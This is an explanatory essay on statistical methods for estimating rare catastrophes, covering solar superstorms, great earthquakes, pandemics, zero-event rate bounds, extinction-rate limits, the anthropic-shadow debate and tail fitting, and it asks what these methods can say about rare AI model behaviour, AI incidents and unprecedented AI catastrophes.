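# What Methods for Estimating Rare Natural Catastrophes Can and Cannot Say About Unprecedented AI Failures

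## How the frequency of a rare catastrophe is expressed, and what makes AI failures different

Catastrophe risk analysts estimate how often rare, destructive events happen. Insurers use the results to set premiums, engineers to write building codes, and governments to decide how much to spend on preparation. The worst events are also the rarest, so analysts usually have few cases to study. Geophysicists and epidemiologists have worked on this problem for decades and have statistical methods for it. The problem is harder for people who worry about failures of artificial intelligence (AI), because the failures they fear most have never happened. How much each of the older methods can help them depends on whether its requirements are met for AI.

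### Three hazards and their records

A solar superstorm begins when an eruption on the Sun throws a cloud of magnetised gas, called a coronal mass ejection, towards Earth. The cloud disturbs Earth's magnetic field, which drives electric currents through power grids. Physicists grade these storms by Dst, an index in nanotesla (nT) on which larger negative values mean stronger storms. The Carrington event of September 1859, the reference case, reached about −949 nT, based on readings at Bombay. The storm of May 1921 reached about −907 nT, and *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February* (Hayakawa, Cliver and colleagues, 2023) puts the 1872 storm at −834 nT or stronger. That makes three storms of comparable strength on record since systematic magnetic measurement began in the 1830s. The strongest storm of the space age, in March 1989, reached only −589 nT. In July 2012 a huge eruption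 left the far side of the Sun, and *Extreme solar events* (Cliver, Schrijver and colleagues, 2022) reports that it might have caused a stronger storm than the Carrington event had it faced Earth. The paper also cites a US National Research Council estimate that a severe storm could cost $1 trillion to $2 trillion in its first year.

A magnitude 9 earthquake happens when a fault hundreds of kilometres long suddenly slips at a boundary where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. Each whole step up the logarithmic magnitude scale means roughly 32 times as much energy. The US Geological Survey's *20 Largest Earthquakes in the World* includes five since 1900 that reached 9.0: Kamchatka in 1952, Chile in 1960 (the largest, at 9.5), Alaska in 1964, Sumatra in 2004 and Japan in 2011.

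A pandemic is an epidemic that spreads across the world, but the word is loosely defined, which makes pandemics hard to count. *Pandemic COVID-19 Joins History's Pandemic Legion* describes it as always having been a popular term, never a scientific one. Think Global Health noted that the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on cross-border disease, did not define it either when COVID-19 emerged. Historians generally agree that the first influenza pandemic was in 1580, according to *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza*, and the record becomes more reliable from 1650. *Evidence for history-dependence of influenza pandemic emergence* builds three alternative timelines back to 1700 because its sources disagree about which outbreaks qualify. All three include 1889, 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Adding COVID-19, which was caused by a coronavirus, makes six pandemics since 1889.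 They differ enormously in size. The influenza of 1918–19 killed an estimated 50 million people, according to *Which Virus Will Cause the Next Pandemic?*, far more than the influenza pandemics that followed.

### Rates, return periods and the Poisson model

Analysts express the frequency of a rare catastrophe as an exceedance probability, which is the chance that at least one event above a stated size occurs in a stated period. The figure means nothing without both the size and the period. Small earthquakes happen all the time, for instance, so a frequency that counted earthquakes of every size would not be useful. American seismic maps instead show the strength of shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years.

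The return period expresses the same information as the average time between events above a stated size. It equals one divided by the yearly rate, so an event with a rate of 0.01 a year has a return period of 100 years. The term often misleads people. USGS's *100-year flood* explains that such a flood can come two years in a row, because last year's flood does not lower this year's chance. The great earthquakes have also come at uneven intervals. They have averaged about 25 years apart since 1900, but three fell within twelve years, then none for forty, then two within seven.

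Both terms depend on exposure, the amount of opportunity for an event. For earthquakes and solar storms the natural unit is the year, and USGS's *Earthquake Hazards 201* uses "exposure time" for the 50 years in the map's title. Years are a poor unit when the number of opportunities per year grows. An airline that doubles its flights doubles its exposure to crashes over the same number of years.

Getting from a rate to a probability takes some assumption about how events fall in time. The usual starting point is the Poisson model, in which events occur independently of one another and at a constant average rate. Imagine cutting the period into a great many short slices, each with the same tiny chance of an event, whatever happened in the others. The chance of no event at all is the product of the chances of getting safely through every slice. As the slices shrink, that product approaches exp(−rate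 × time). The chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

P = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

A 100-year event has a rate of 0.01 a year. Over a decade, rate × time is 0.1, so the probability of at least one event is 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5%. Over a century, rate × time is 1, so the probability is 1 − exp(−1), or about 63%. Adding up the yearly chances would give 10% for the decade, which is close enough, but 100% for the century, which is badly wrong because under this model 37% of centuries have no event and 26% have two or more.

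The formula can also convert a probability over several years into an annual rate. USGS's *What is earthquake hazard?* converts a 5% chance in 50 years to a rate of about 0.00103 a year, or a return period of 975 years. The formula also makes figures from different fields comparable. *Pandemic risk* cites a modelling exercise for the insurance industry that put the annual risk of an influenza outbreak on the scale of 1918 at between 0.5% and 1%. Over a century, that amounts to a chance of roughly 39% to 63% of at least one such outbreak.

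Both assumptions of the Poisson model can fail. Aftershocks depend on the earthquake that triggered them, so USGS removes them from its catalogue before estimating rates. Some seismologists also use "renewal" models, described in USGS's *Time-Dependent Earthquake Probability Maps*, in which the chance of an earthquake depends on the time since the last one. *Evidence for history-dependence of influenza pandemic emergence* challenges the idea that influenza pandemics occur independently of earlier ones.

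The constant rate is a case of a broader assumption, stationarity, which is that the process producing events does not change over the period studied. This assumption fails for a river when a new dam or a spreading city changes how water runs off the land. Hydrologists then have to re-estimate the floods because the old record no longer describes the river. The assumption holds much better for earthquakes. Tectonic plates move much as they did in 1952, so a seismologist can pool the earthquakes of 1952 and 2011 with little concern. It holds less well for pandemics, since the world's population has more than quadrupled since 1918 and both travel and medicine have changed greatly.

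### Why the record has to be stretched, and two ways to be wrong

Records are too short to estimate the frequency of the rarest catastrophes by counting them. Modern databases of magnetic storms, for example, generally begin in 1957–58, so they probably don't include a 1,000-year storm. An engineer who wants to protect a power grid against one still needs to know how large it would be. The standard method is to fit a curve to the sizes of recorded storms and extend it to rarer ones. *The Sun and Space Weather* (2022) gives an example in which the curve puts the 100-year storm at −603 nT and the 1,000-year storm at −845 nT.

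Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the historical storms. Hayakawa and colleagues estimate that storms of about −845 nT or stronger hit Earth in 1859, 1872 and 1921. If such storms come once in a thousand years on average, the Poisson model gives a chance of only about one in a thousand of seeing three or more in the roughly 190 years of magnetic records. That could be extraordinary bad luck, but it is far more likely that the curve underestimates how often such storms occur or that the reconstructed strengths are too high.

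The example illustrates two kinds of uncertainty. The first remains even if the model is right. An analyst who knew the true rate still could not say whether the next decade would bring a storm, and one who must estimate the rate from a few events will be off by an amount that statistics can describe. The second is uncertainty about the model itself, including whether the curve has the right shape, the events are independent, and the data are sound. Even a wide interval calculated from a model covers only the first kind.

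Estimates for a repeat of the Carrington storm are uncertain because of both limited data and the choice of model. Love, in *Uncertainties in estimates of the occurrence rate of rare space weather events*, used a Poisson model with one such event since 1859 and got a 6.3% chance per decade, with a 95% interval from under 0.1% to 23%. The interval is so wide because the estimate rests on a single event. Pete Riley assumed that storm sizes follow a power law (a tail in which multiplying the size by a constant always divides the frequency by the same factor) and got 12%. The gap between 6.3% and 12% comes from the choice of model. Neither figure reflects the doubt about how strong the 1859 storm was. Love's count assumes it reached −1,760 nT, nearly twice the strength that Hayakawa and colleagues give for it.

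### Three kinds of AI failure

The phrase "AI failure" covers both a chatbot that gives out instructions for making chlorine gas and a permanent loss of human control. The two have very little in common statistically. Failures fall into three kinds, depending on what data exist for them.

**Rare model behaviour** is an unwanted output or action that a given AI model produces in a tiny share of its uses. A developer can test the same model many times, but deployment involves far more queries than testing. According to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a typical test contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Exposure is therefore measured in queries instead of years, and the Poisson formula works as before. Suppose a model misbehaves once in ten million queries. A test of 1,000 queries then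 has a 0.01% chance of catching the misbehaviour, while a service that handles a billion queries a day will produce about a hundred cases daily. Developers therefore also have to extrapolate, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws on extreme value theory to do so, the mathematics of maxima that hydrologists use for floods.

Stationarity can also hold for this kind of failure, at least for a while, because a model stays the same until its developer changes it. Users' queries can still change, and Jones and colleagues have to assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. They note that data from a trial release can partly correct a mismatch but cannot account for later shifts in what people ask.

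**A large AI incident** is a single event in which AI causes serious but bounded loss, such as many deaths or billions of dollars. Some have occurred, mostly towards the small end, so analysts have a short record to work from, much like a seismologist with a short earthquake catalogue. This record is harder to use because, as with pandemics, it is unclear what counts (how much of the harm must the AI have caused?), and it is also unclear what to divide the count by. Suppose the use of AI doubles every year while the risk per use stays fixed. We should then expect about as many incidents next year as in all previous years together, far more than an analyst would predict by dividing past incidents by past years. The risk per use will also change, because developers keep replacing the systems with more capable ones. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood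 of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 numerical claims about threats such as extinction and the collapse of civilisation. It mentions one researcher, Roman Yampolskiy, who looked for a regularity in past AI failures, but he did not put a probability on future ones.

**An AI catastrophe** is an AI failure of global scale, such as lasting loss of human control. A frequentist probability reflects how often something has happened in repeated observations, and no AI catastrophe has ever been observed. A Bayesian probability is a degree of belief, which starts from a prior (a judgement made before the evidence) and changes as evidence arrives. Beard and colleagues point out that priors usually matter little in science, because evidence soon outweighs them, but matter disproportionately for existential risk, because so little evidence arrives.

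Smaller events can be evidence about an unprecedented one if the same process produces both. A solar storm twice as strong as Carrington's would be unprecedented in the magnetic record, yet physicists can say something about it because the same Sun has produced many smaller storms. Even this inference is shaky, since Cliver and colleagues see evidence that the physics of some extreme events differs from that of merely large ones. With AI, we don't know whether a chatbot's bad answers and a loss of human control are the small and large ends of one process. If they are, data on bad answers is informative about loss of control. But if they have little to do with each other, no amount of that data will give a frequency for loss of control.

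An estimate for a rare catastrophe can draw on six steps, roughly in order of how much they ask of the analyst's judgement:

1. Count the events above a stated size and divide by the exposure. If there are none, work out how high the rate could be and still plausibly have produced none.
2. Fit a tail, the part of the distribution that covers the largest and rarest events, and extend it beyond the record.
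3. Look for a physical upper limit at which the tail has to stop.
4. Check whether the average loss settles down as data accumulate, and allow for a hazard that changes over time.
5. Borrow frequencies from other cases that seem similar enough.
6. Where no usable record exists, build the estimate from the parts of a scenario and from expert judgement.

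## Counting a handful of events, or none

The simplest estimate of a rate is the number of events divided by the length of the record. When there are only a few events to count, it takes some statistics to work out how far this estimate could be from the true rate.

Love (2012), in *Credible occurrence probabilities for extreme geophysical events*, gives a formula short enough for a pocket calculator. If k events occurred in τ years, the yearly rate probably lies in this interval:

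(1/τ) × [(√k − z/2)², (√k + z/2)²]

The number z sets the interval's width in standard deviations, the usual measure of scatter. Setting z to 1 gives a 68.3% interval, and setting it to 2 gives a 95.4% interval, usually rounded to 95%. Love uses square roots because the scatter of a Poisson count grows with its size. If we expect 100 events, the actual number will typically be off by about 10, and if we expect 4, by about 2. The square root of the count is typically off by about one half in both cases. So Love takes the square root of the count, adds and subtracts z/2, and squares the two results to get the ends of the interval.

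### One superstorm or three

Counting the Carrington storm as one event in the 167 years from 1859 to 2026 again gives a chance of about 6% per decade. If the storms of 1872 and 1921 count as its equals, the chance rises to about 16%.

| Storms counted since 1859 | Chance per decade | 68% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 1.5% to 13% | 0% to 21% |
| Three | 16% | 9% to 26% | 3% to 36% |

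The zero in the top row can't be right, because the Carrington storm happened. Love's formula is an approximation that is inaccurate when the count is this small. An exact Poisson calculation for a single event raises the upper end from 21% to 28%.

The choice between the two rows depends on how strong the 1859 storm was. Researchers still dispute this, and no formula can settle it, since the intervals are calculated as if the count were known. Counts also change as historians work through the archives. In an earlier set of slides, Love counted three storms of at least 589 nT since 1859 and put the chance of another at about 18% per decade. In the data that Hayakawa and colleagues collect, five storms reached that level, including one in September 1909 at about −595 nT. Five storms would raise the chance to about 26%.

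Both rows of the table also share a bias. The record starts in 1859 because the Carrington storm came that year, so it was certain to contain at least one storm. An analyst who starts counting at a storm and continues for τ years should expect to count rate × τ later storms plus the first. Dividing the total by τ therefore overestimates the rate by 1/τ on average, which is a third of the estimate when the count is three and the whole estimate when the count is one.

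The remedy is to start the record at a date chosen without regard to the storms. Starting in the 1830s, when systematic magnetic measurements began, lowers the estimated chance per decade to 5% if we count one storm and 15% if we count three. Starting in 1770 to include that September's storm, whose aurora reached about as close to the equator as Carrington's, would repeat the mistake of letting a storm determine the start date.

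The choice of threshold can cause the same trouble. Love's threshold of 589 nT is the strength of the March 1989 storm, so that storm was bound to count. An analyst should ideally fix both the start date and the threshold before looking at the events.

Data on more events would help more than better formulas. Love suggests searching old observatory records for forgotten storms and using satellites to count the solar eruptions that miss Earth. Love also notes that nitrate records in ice cores, which some researchers had hoped would preserve traces of much older solar outbursts, now appear unreliable.

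### When nothing has happened

The count for AI catastrophes is zero, and Love's formula does not work for a count of zero. With k = 0 and z = 2, both ends of the interval equal 1/τ, so the interval has no width. Dividing the count by τ is worse, because it gives a rate of zero, which would mean that an event that has not yet happened cannot happen in the future.

It makes more sense to ask how high the rate could be and still plausibly have produced nothing. Under the Poisson model, the chance of no event in T years is exp(−rate × T), which shrinks as the rate rises. The limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

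exp(−rate × T) = 0.05

rate = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

When no events have occurred in an observation period of length T, statisticians use the rule of three to set an upper limit on the event rate. If the true rate were above 3/T, the chance of seeing no events would be less than 5%, so 3/T is a 95% upper limit. This limit is easy to misread as an estimate of the rate, but a hazard that could never happen would have the same limit, because it would also produce no events.

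An analyst who needs a best guess has to start from a prior. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every possible value as equally plausible at the outset, which gives an estimate of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k events in n trials. For a rate over time, the same approach adds one imaginary event to the count, so T years without an event give an estimate of 1/T per year.

The weakness of Laplace's rule is that treating all rates as equally plausible does not treat all return periods as equally plausible, even though a rate and a return period describe the same thing. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys devised a prior that gives consistent answers whichever of the two is used. It amounts to adding half an event to the count, so a record with no events gives an average rate of 0.5/T. Love uses the Jeffreys prior for storms and earthquakes and finds that its intervals nearly match those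 of frequentist statistics.

An analyst can reasonably choose a prior that adds one imaginary event to the count or one that adds half an event. The choice hardly matters after fifty real events, but after none it changes the estimated rate by a factor of two, because the imaginary event is the whole numerator. The Carrington estimate has much the same problem. If we exclude the Carrington storm because the observation period starts with it, and don't count the 1872 and 1921 storms as its equals, no events remain, and Laplace's rule gives a rate of 1/167 a year, the same as the biased count.

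### Four years of chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so people have used chatbots widely for about four years without an AI catastrophe. The three methods give these results:

| Method | Rate after T clean years | Rate after four clean years | Chance of an event in one year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three (95% upper limit) | 3/T | 0.75 a year | 53% |
| Laplace's rule | 1/T | 0.25 a year | 22% |
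| Jeffreys prior | 0.5/T | 0.125 a year | 12% |

The upper limit allows a better-than-even chance of catastrophe next year because four years is a very short record, not because there is evidence that the risk is anywhere near that high. Bringing the limit down to 1% a year would take 300 years without a catastrophe. The 22% and 12% are not findings about AI, since they would be the same for any hazard that had gone four years without an event.

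The clean record is evidence against extreme claims. If AI catastrophes happened once a year on average, the chance of four years without one would be less than 2%. But the record does very little to settle the disagreements people actually have. The chance of four clean years is 67% at a rate of 10% a year and 96% at a rate of 1% a year, so the record shifts the odds between those two rates towards the lower one by a factor of only 1.4.

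Counting queries instead of years expresses the same evidence in different units, although the resulting number looks far more reassuring. Suppose that chatbots have answered a trillion queries so far, at an even pace of 250 billion a year, and that none of them led to a catastrophe. The rule of three then puts the rate below 3 per trillion queries. At 250 billion queries a year, that limit is 0.75 catastrophes a year, the same as the limit from counting years.

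The choice of what to count matters once exposure grows. Suppose use has doubled every year, so the four years brought 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of queries and the fifth will bring 16. Counting years still gives an upper limit of 0.75 expected catastrophes for the fifth year, while counting queries gives 3 × 16/15, or 3.2. An analyst could also count releases. If developers had released 30 major models without a catastrophe, the limit would be about 10% per release, however many queries each model had answered.

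The right unit to count depends on how a catastrophe would come about. If each query carries its own small chance of disaster, because any user might get usable instructions for a weapon, it makes sense to count queries. But if the danger arises when a developer builds a system with some new ability, one release could matter more than a trillion queries. A trillion conversations with a model that lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe are closer to one trial than to a trillion independent ones, because they all share that limitation.

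A tight limit on the failure rate per query is still useful for rare model behaviour, since the model stays fixed. A test of 3,000 queries without a bad answer puts the rate below 1 in 1,000, but at a billion queries a day, that still allows up to a million bad answers. Someone also has to check the test answers, because unnoticed failures would be counted as successes.

None of these limits covers a more capable future model, because they all assume a constant rate. If only a system above some level of capability could take control from people, and nobody has built one yet, exposure to that hazard has been zero. With T = 0, the limit of 3/T is infinite, so the clean record provides no information about the rate.

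### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

Humans have survived natural hazards for much longer. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the extinction rate was a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is exp(−μt). They then reason as in the rule of three, but with different cut-offs. At a rate of about 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving this long is one in ten, so they regard higher rates as unlikely. At about 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance is one in a million, so they regard rates above that as almost impossible. The usual 5% cut-off would put the limit at about 1 in 67,000. Using the two million years for which the genus *Homo* has existed lowers the one-in-ten limit to 1 in 870,000.

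The argument is attractive because it doesn't require a list of hazards. Humanity has survived unknown dangers as well as known ones, but adding up separate estimates for asteroids, eruptions and exploding stars would leave out any danger that scientists haven't thought of.

The fossil record gives some independent support. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates for mammals as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year, which is well within their limits for our own species. Most volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres probably come nowhere near wiping out humanity, so an estimate that they happen every 17,000 years is compatible with the 1-in-87,000 limit on the yearly chance of extinction. The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Sumatra, happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that people in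 South Africa thrived before and after it.

The limits apply only to hazards that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they give no guarantee about nuclear weapons or climate change, and they warn against dismissing risks from future technologies, including artificial general intelligence. When the rate varies, the method limits only its average over the whole 200,000 years. Suppose that AI had posed an extinction rate of 0.75 a year for the past four years, starting in 2022. Averaged over 200,000 years, that is about 1 in 67,000 a year, far below the limit of 1 in 14,000, so humanity's long survival does not rule out such an enormous recent risk.

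The long record still helps us check risk estimates for a natural hazard that modern life has made worse. Anyone who thinks that natural disease has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending humanity each year has to believe that modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by as much as 870 under the tightest limit. People can then debate whether modern conditions have had that large an effect. AI has no natural baseline to multiply, so we can't check estimates of its risk this way.

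### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers doubt that survival is evidence at all, because all observers will find that their own species has survived so far, however dangerous their universe is. Tegmark and Bostrom raised this problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) for cosmic disasters such as a vacuum collapse spreading at the speed of light.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) make this warning general. They argue that estimates from Earth's own record are too low because the record cannot include histories that leave no observers, which lie in what they call the anthropic shadow. They think the problem affects estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and very strong solar flares. It would not affect estimates for ordinary superstorms, since people survive them.

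Their argument uses a toy model, which Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already set out. Let P be the chance of a catastrophe in some period and Q the chance that humanity survives it. By Bayes's rule, the chance that survivors will find a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose the probability of a catastrophe in a given period is P = 0.5, and the probability that humanity survives it is Q = 0.1. Survivors would find a catastrophe in only one period out of eleven, because most catastrophes leave nobody to find them. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the true probability is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate from their record. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues would put no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

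Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the calculation but not the conclusion. If eruptions are that frequent and that deadly, survivors will find fewer of them than the true rate would suggest. But people who look at a geological record are trying to infer the true rate, and their survival is also evidence, because long survival is much more likely if eruptions are rare.

Suppose two eruptions occurred in 22 periods and humanity survived both, though each had a 90% chance of causing human extinction. We can compare a true eruption rate of 1 in 2 per period with a rate of 1 in 11, which is the record taken at face value.

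- Among worlds that survive, a record of two eruptions is about 15 times as likely if the rate is 1 in 2. This is the effect behind the anthropic shadow.
- But surviving all 22 periods is about 79,000 times as likely if the rate is 1 in 11.

Together, the evidence favours 1 in 11 by about 5,000 to 1. Simply comparing how well each rate predicts two eruptions in 22 periods, without accounting for the anthropic shadow, gives exactly the same figure. The figures match because, once we know that there were two eruptions, the chance of surviving both is Q² whatever the value of P, so survival adds no information about P. The same factor appears in the general formula that Ćirković and colleagues give for a series of disasters, and it doesn't contain the rate there either.

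Thomas also addresses the feeling that our position is special because we couldn't have seen anything else. Suppose Jill lives on Mars and would be safe if life on Earth ended. She estimates the eruption rate from Earth's record in the ordinary way. Jack, on Earth, has the same record. The only thing he knows that might be relevant and that Jill doesn't know is that he is Jack, which has no bearing on volcanoes.

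Toby Crisford's 2022 blog post *Against Anthropic Shadow* reaches the same result and tests the idea that we should treat our own existence as guaranteed with a game of Russian roulette. You are handed one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and survive. If surviving were no evidence about which gun you hold, you would have no reason to prefer it for a second round. Yet players who keep their gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while players who switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance. I find it hard to see how a defender of the anthropic shadow could answer this argument.

 

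Crisford can rescue the anthropic shadow only by assuming that there are a great many inhabited planets and that we should reason as if we were a random sample of the observers who live at the same point in their planet's history as we do. "The same point" is ambiguous, since it could mean 4.5 billion years after the planet formed or 100,000 years after its inhabitants began to speak. If we are sampled from a broader group of observers, the calculation gives the ordinary estimate plus a version of the doomsday argument, the much-disputed claim that humanity's future is probably short because we would otherwise be surprisingly early in its history. Thomas likewise concedes that philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and that the reply depends partly on taking a side.

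The dispute also bears on the limits on the natural extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the survivorship problem by supposing that humans must pass some further step, such as language or science, before they can study their own past. If that step comes by chance at a constant rate, the limits loosen by less than a factor of two, however slow the step. If the extinction rate were very high, the few species that reached the step would have done so early, and would look back on a short history. The limits fail only if the step takes a nearly fixed time close to 200,000 years. They find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

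Thomas argues that the limits hold even in that case. We know that humanity has lasted 200,000 years and has already passed the step. The time the step takes does not depend on the extinction rate, so it cancels when rates are compared, leaving exp(−μt) as before. Tegmark and Bostrom used the late formation of the Earth to get around the survivorship problem, and concluded with 95% confidence that sterilising events happen less than once in 2.5 billion years on average. By the same reasoning as before, Thomas simply applies the rule of three to the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang and gets 4.5 billion years.

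If Thomas and Crisford are right, as the roulette example strongly suggests, the absence of AI catastrophes so far does not need to be discounted for survivorship bias either. Many AI catastrophes, including a lasting loss of human control, would leave people alive to record them anyway. But the roulette player learns something from surviving the first round only because the second round can use the same gun. Replacing an AI model with a more capable one is like changing the gun, so having survived the old model is much weaker evidence about the new one.

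## Fitting a tail to the record: solar superstorms

Fitting a tail uses the hundreds of storms weaker than a superstorm, extending the curve of their sizes to the strength of the Carrington storm. Counting only superstorms leaves a handful of events at most. Researchers have fitted tails to much the same measurements, and their estimates of the chance of another storm as strong as Carrington range from 0.33% to 12% per decade.

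### From hourly readings to separate storms

The analyst starts by choosing a measure of size. Most studies use Dst, an hourly average of the magnetic disturbance at four low-latitude observatories, with records going back to 1957. (From here on, storm strengths omit the minus sign, so a 589 nT storm is one where Dst fell to −589.) Other measures can give different answers, because a storm that is extreme by one measure may be ordinary by another. *On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events* (Riley, 2012) analysed solar flares, the speeds of coronal mass ejections, Dst, and the solar protons that some researchers infer from nitrate in polar ice. Riley's 2014 talk of the same title put the chance of a Carrington-class event at 12% per decade based on Dst and 3% based on the protons.

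The analyst then groups the readings into storms. The Dst series holds more than half a million hourly values, but one storm can span dozens of them, so treating each hour as a separate observation would greatly overstate the evidence. In *Geomagnetic Storms*, a study for the grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, David Roodman (2015) took all readings above 100 nT and merged any within 48 hours of each other, which left 373 storms between 1957 and 2014, or about 65 per decade. Riley also used a cut-off of 100 nT but counted 746 storms in 46 years, or 162 per decade. In *A second look at “On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events”*, Stephen Parrott (2015) complains that Riley never defines where one storm ends and the next begins, so nobody else can reproduce the count.

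Since the curve only has to describe strong storms, the analyst also picks a threshold and fits the curve to the storms above it. If the threshold is low, most of those storms are weak and may follow a different pattern from the strong ones, but if it is high, there may be too few storms to fit.

Riley's results for coronal mass ejections show how much the choice of threshold can matter. A fit to all ejections faster than 700 km/s gave an 85% chance per decade of one above 5,000 km/s, the speed Riley took as extreme. Riley rejected this as not credible, fitted only those faster than 2,000 km/s, and got 12%. Parrott calls this cherry-picking, since a sound method should have given a believable answer the first time. Other researchers cited by Roodman found that the fastest ejections don't follow the same pattern as slower ones, which is a reason to use the higher threshold, but Riley chose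 it only after seeing the first result.

### Three shapes for the tail

Under a power law, the share of storms reaching strength x, among those above a threshold m, is

P(X ≥ x) = (x/m)^(−a)

If a is 3, storms twice as strong are eight times rarer, whether the strength doubles from 100 to 200 nT or from 800 to 1,600 nT.

A lognormal tail follows from assuming that the logarithm of a storm's strength has a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s:

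P(X ≥ x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/s)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Each doubling of strength now makes storms rarer by a larger factor than the doubling before. A physical argument also supports this shape. If a storm's strength is the product of many random influences, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. Love and colleagues (2024) apply this argument to magnetic storms in *On the uncertain intensity estimate of the 1859 Carrington storm*, because processes in the space around Earth amplify or weaken one another.

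The generalized Pareto distribution describes the excess y, the amount by which a storm exceeds a threshold u:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets how far typical storms exceed the threshold, and the tail index ξ sets the tail's shape. If ξ is positive, the far tail behaves like a power law with exponent a = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), an exponential tail where each additional nanotesla reduces the frequency by the same percentage. If ξ is negative, the tail stops at u + σ/|ξ|, so no storm can be stronger than that.

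Extreme value theory explains why one formula might cover so many cases. Averages of large samples tend to follow a bell curve whatever the original data look like, and the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem is a similar result for tails. It assumes that events are independent and come from one unchanging distribution whose tail is regular enough, as it is for nearly all standard distributions. Under these conditions, the excesses over the threshold approach a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. A related theorem leads to the generalized extreme value distribution for the largest event in each block of time, such as the strongest storm of each solar cycle.

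The theorem holds in the limit of ever higher thresholds, but it does not specify how high is high enough. One common check is to plot the average excess against the threshold, because the plot should be a straight line wherever the generalized Pareto distribution fits. Roodman chose a threshold of 150 nT this way. The theorem also does not determine ξ, so the analyst has to estimate it from the few storms above the threshold. The extrapolation depends heavily on this estimate. A lognormal distribution has a ξ of zero in the limit, but it approaches that limit so slowly that its tail can easily be mistaken for a power law in a record of realistic length.

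The usual way to estimate the parameters is maximum likelihood, which picks the values under which the observed storms would have been most probable. For a power law with n storms above the threshold, this gives

a = n / [ln(x₁/m) + ln(x₂/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)]

*The distinct flavors of Zipf's law* (2019) points out that such a fit depends only on the geometric mean of the data. The formula therefore returns an exponent for any data, even data that look nothing like a power law.

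### One extrapolation under two tails

In Roodman's data, about 65 storms per decade exceed 100 nT, and about one in ten of those exceeds 250 nT. A power law and an exponential can both pass through these two points.

Under the power law, storms 2.5 times as strong are ten times rarer. A storm of 850 nT, the usual figure for Carrington in these studies, is 8.5 times the 100 nT threshold. Since 2.5 to the power 2.34 is 8.5, the share of storms at least that strong is 10^(−2.34), or about 1 in 220. Under the exponential, storms 150 nT stronger are ten times rarer. Carrington is five steps of 150 nT above the threshold, so the share is 10^(−5), or 1 in 100,000. Multiplying either share by 65 gives the number of such storms per decade.

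| Storm strength | Storms per decade, power law | Storms per decade, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 100 nT | 65 | 65 |
| 250 nT | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 412 nT (May 2024) | 1.9 | 0.54 |
| 589 nT (March 1989) | 0.75 | 0.036 |
| 850 nT (Carrington) | 0.30 | 0.00065 |

Applying the Poisson formula to the bottom row gives a 26% chance per decade under the power law and 0.065% under the exponential. These probabilities differ by a factor of 400, even though the two curves agree exactly at 250 nT.

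The March 1989 row allows a rough check. There has been one storm of at least 589 nT in the nearly seven decades since 1957, whereas the power law predicts about five and the exponential about a quarter of one. The chance of one or none is about 3% under the power law, and the chance of at least one is about 22% under the exponential. The exponential does better, but a single storm is little evidence.

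### Testing whether a curve fits

Analysts used to fit power laws by plotting the data on logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line, and fitting a line by least squares. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2009) showed that this method can give substantially wrong exponents and does not reveal whether the data follow a power law. The paper proposed a three-stage alternative.

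1. For each possible threshold, fit a power law by maximum likelihood and find the largest gap between the fitted cumulative curve and the observed one. This gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Keep the threshold with the smallest gap.
2. Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and fit each one in the same way. If fewer than one in ten has a larger gap than the real data, reject the power law.
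3. Fit rival curves, such as a lognormal, to the same data. Compare the probability that each curve gives to the data, and prefer one only if the difference is larger than chance would explain.

Passing the second stage doesn't show that the data follow a power law, since a small sample often can't rule out a wrong curve. The third stage can also end with no curve clearly better than the others.

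Both problems show up with magnetic storms. *On the lognormality of historical magnetic-storm intensity statistics* (Love, Rigler and colleagues, 2015) found that a lognormal fits the storms of 1957–2012 better than a power law. But *Some experiments in extreme-value statistical modeling of magnetic superstorm intensities* (Love, 2019) tried four distributions, including a lognormal and a generalized Pareto, on data up to 2016. All four fitted well, and no test clearly favoured one. The tests can only compare the curves at the strengths of recorded storms, and the curves differ most outside that range.

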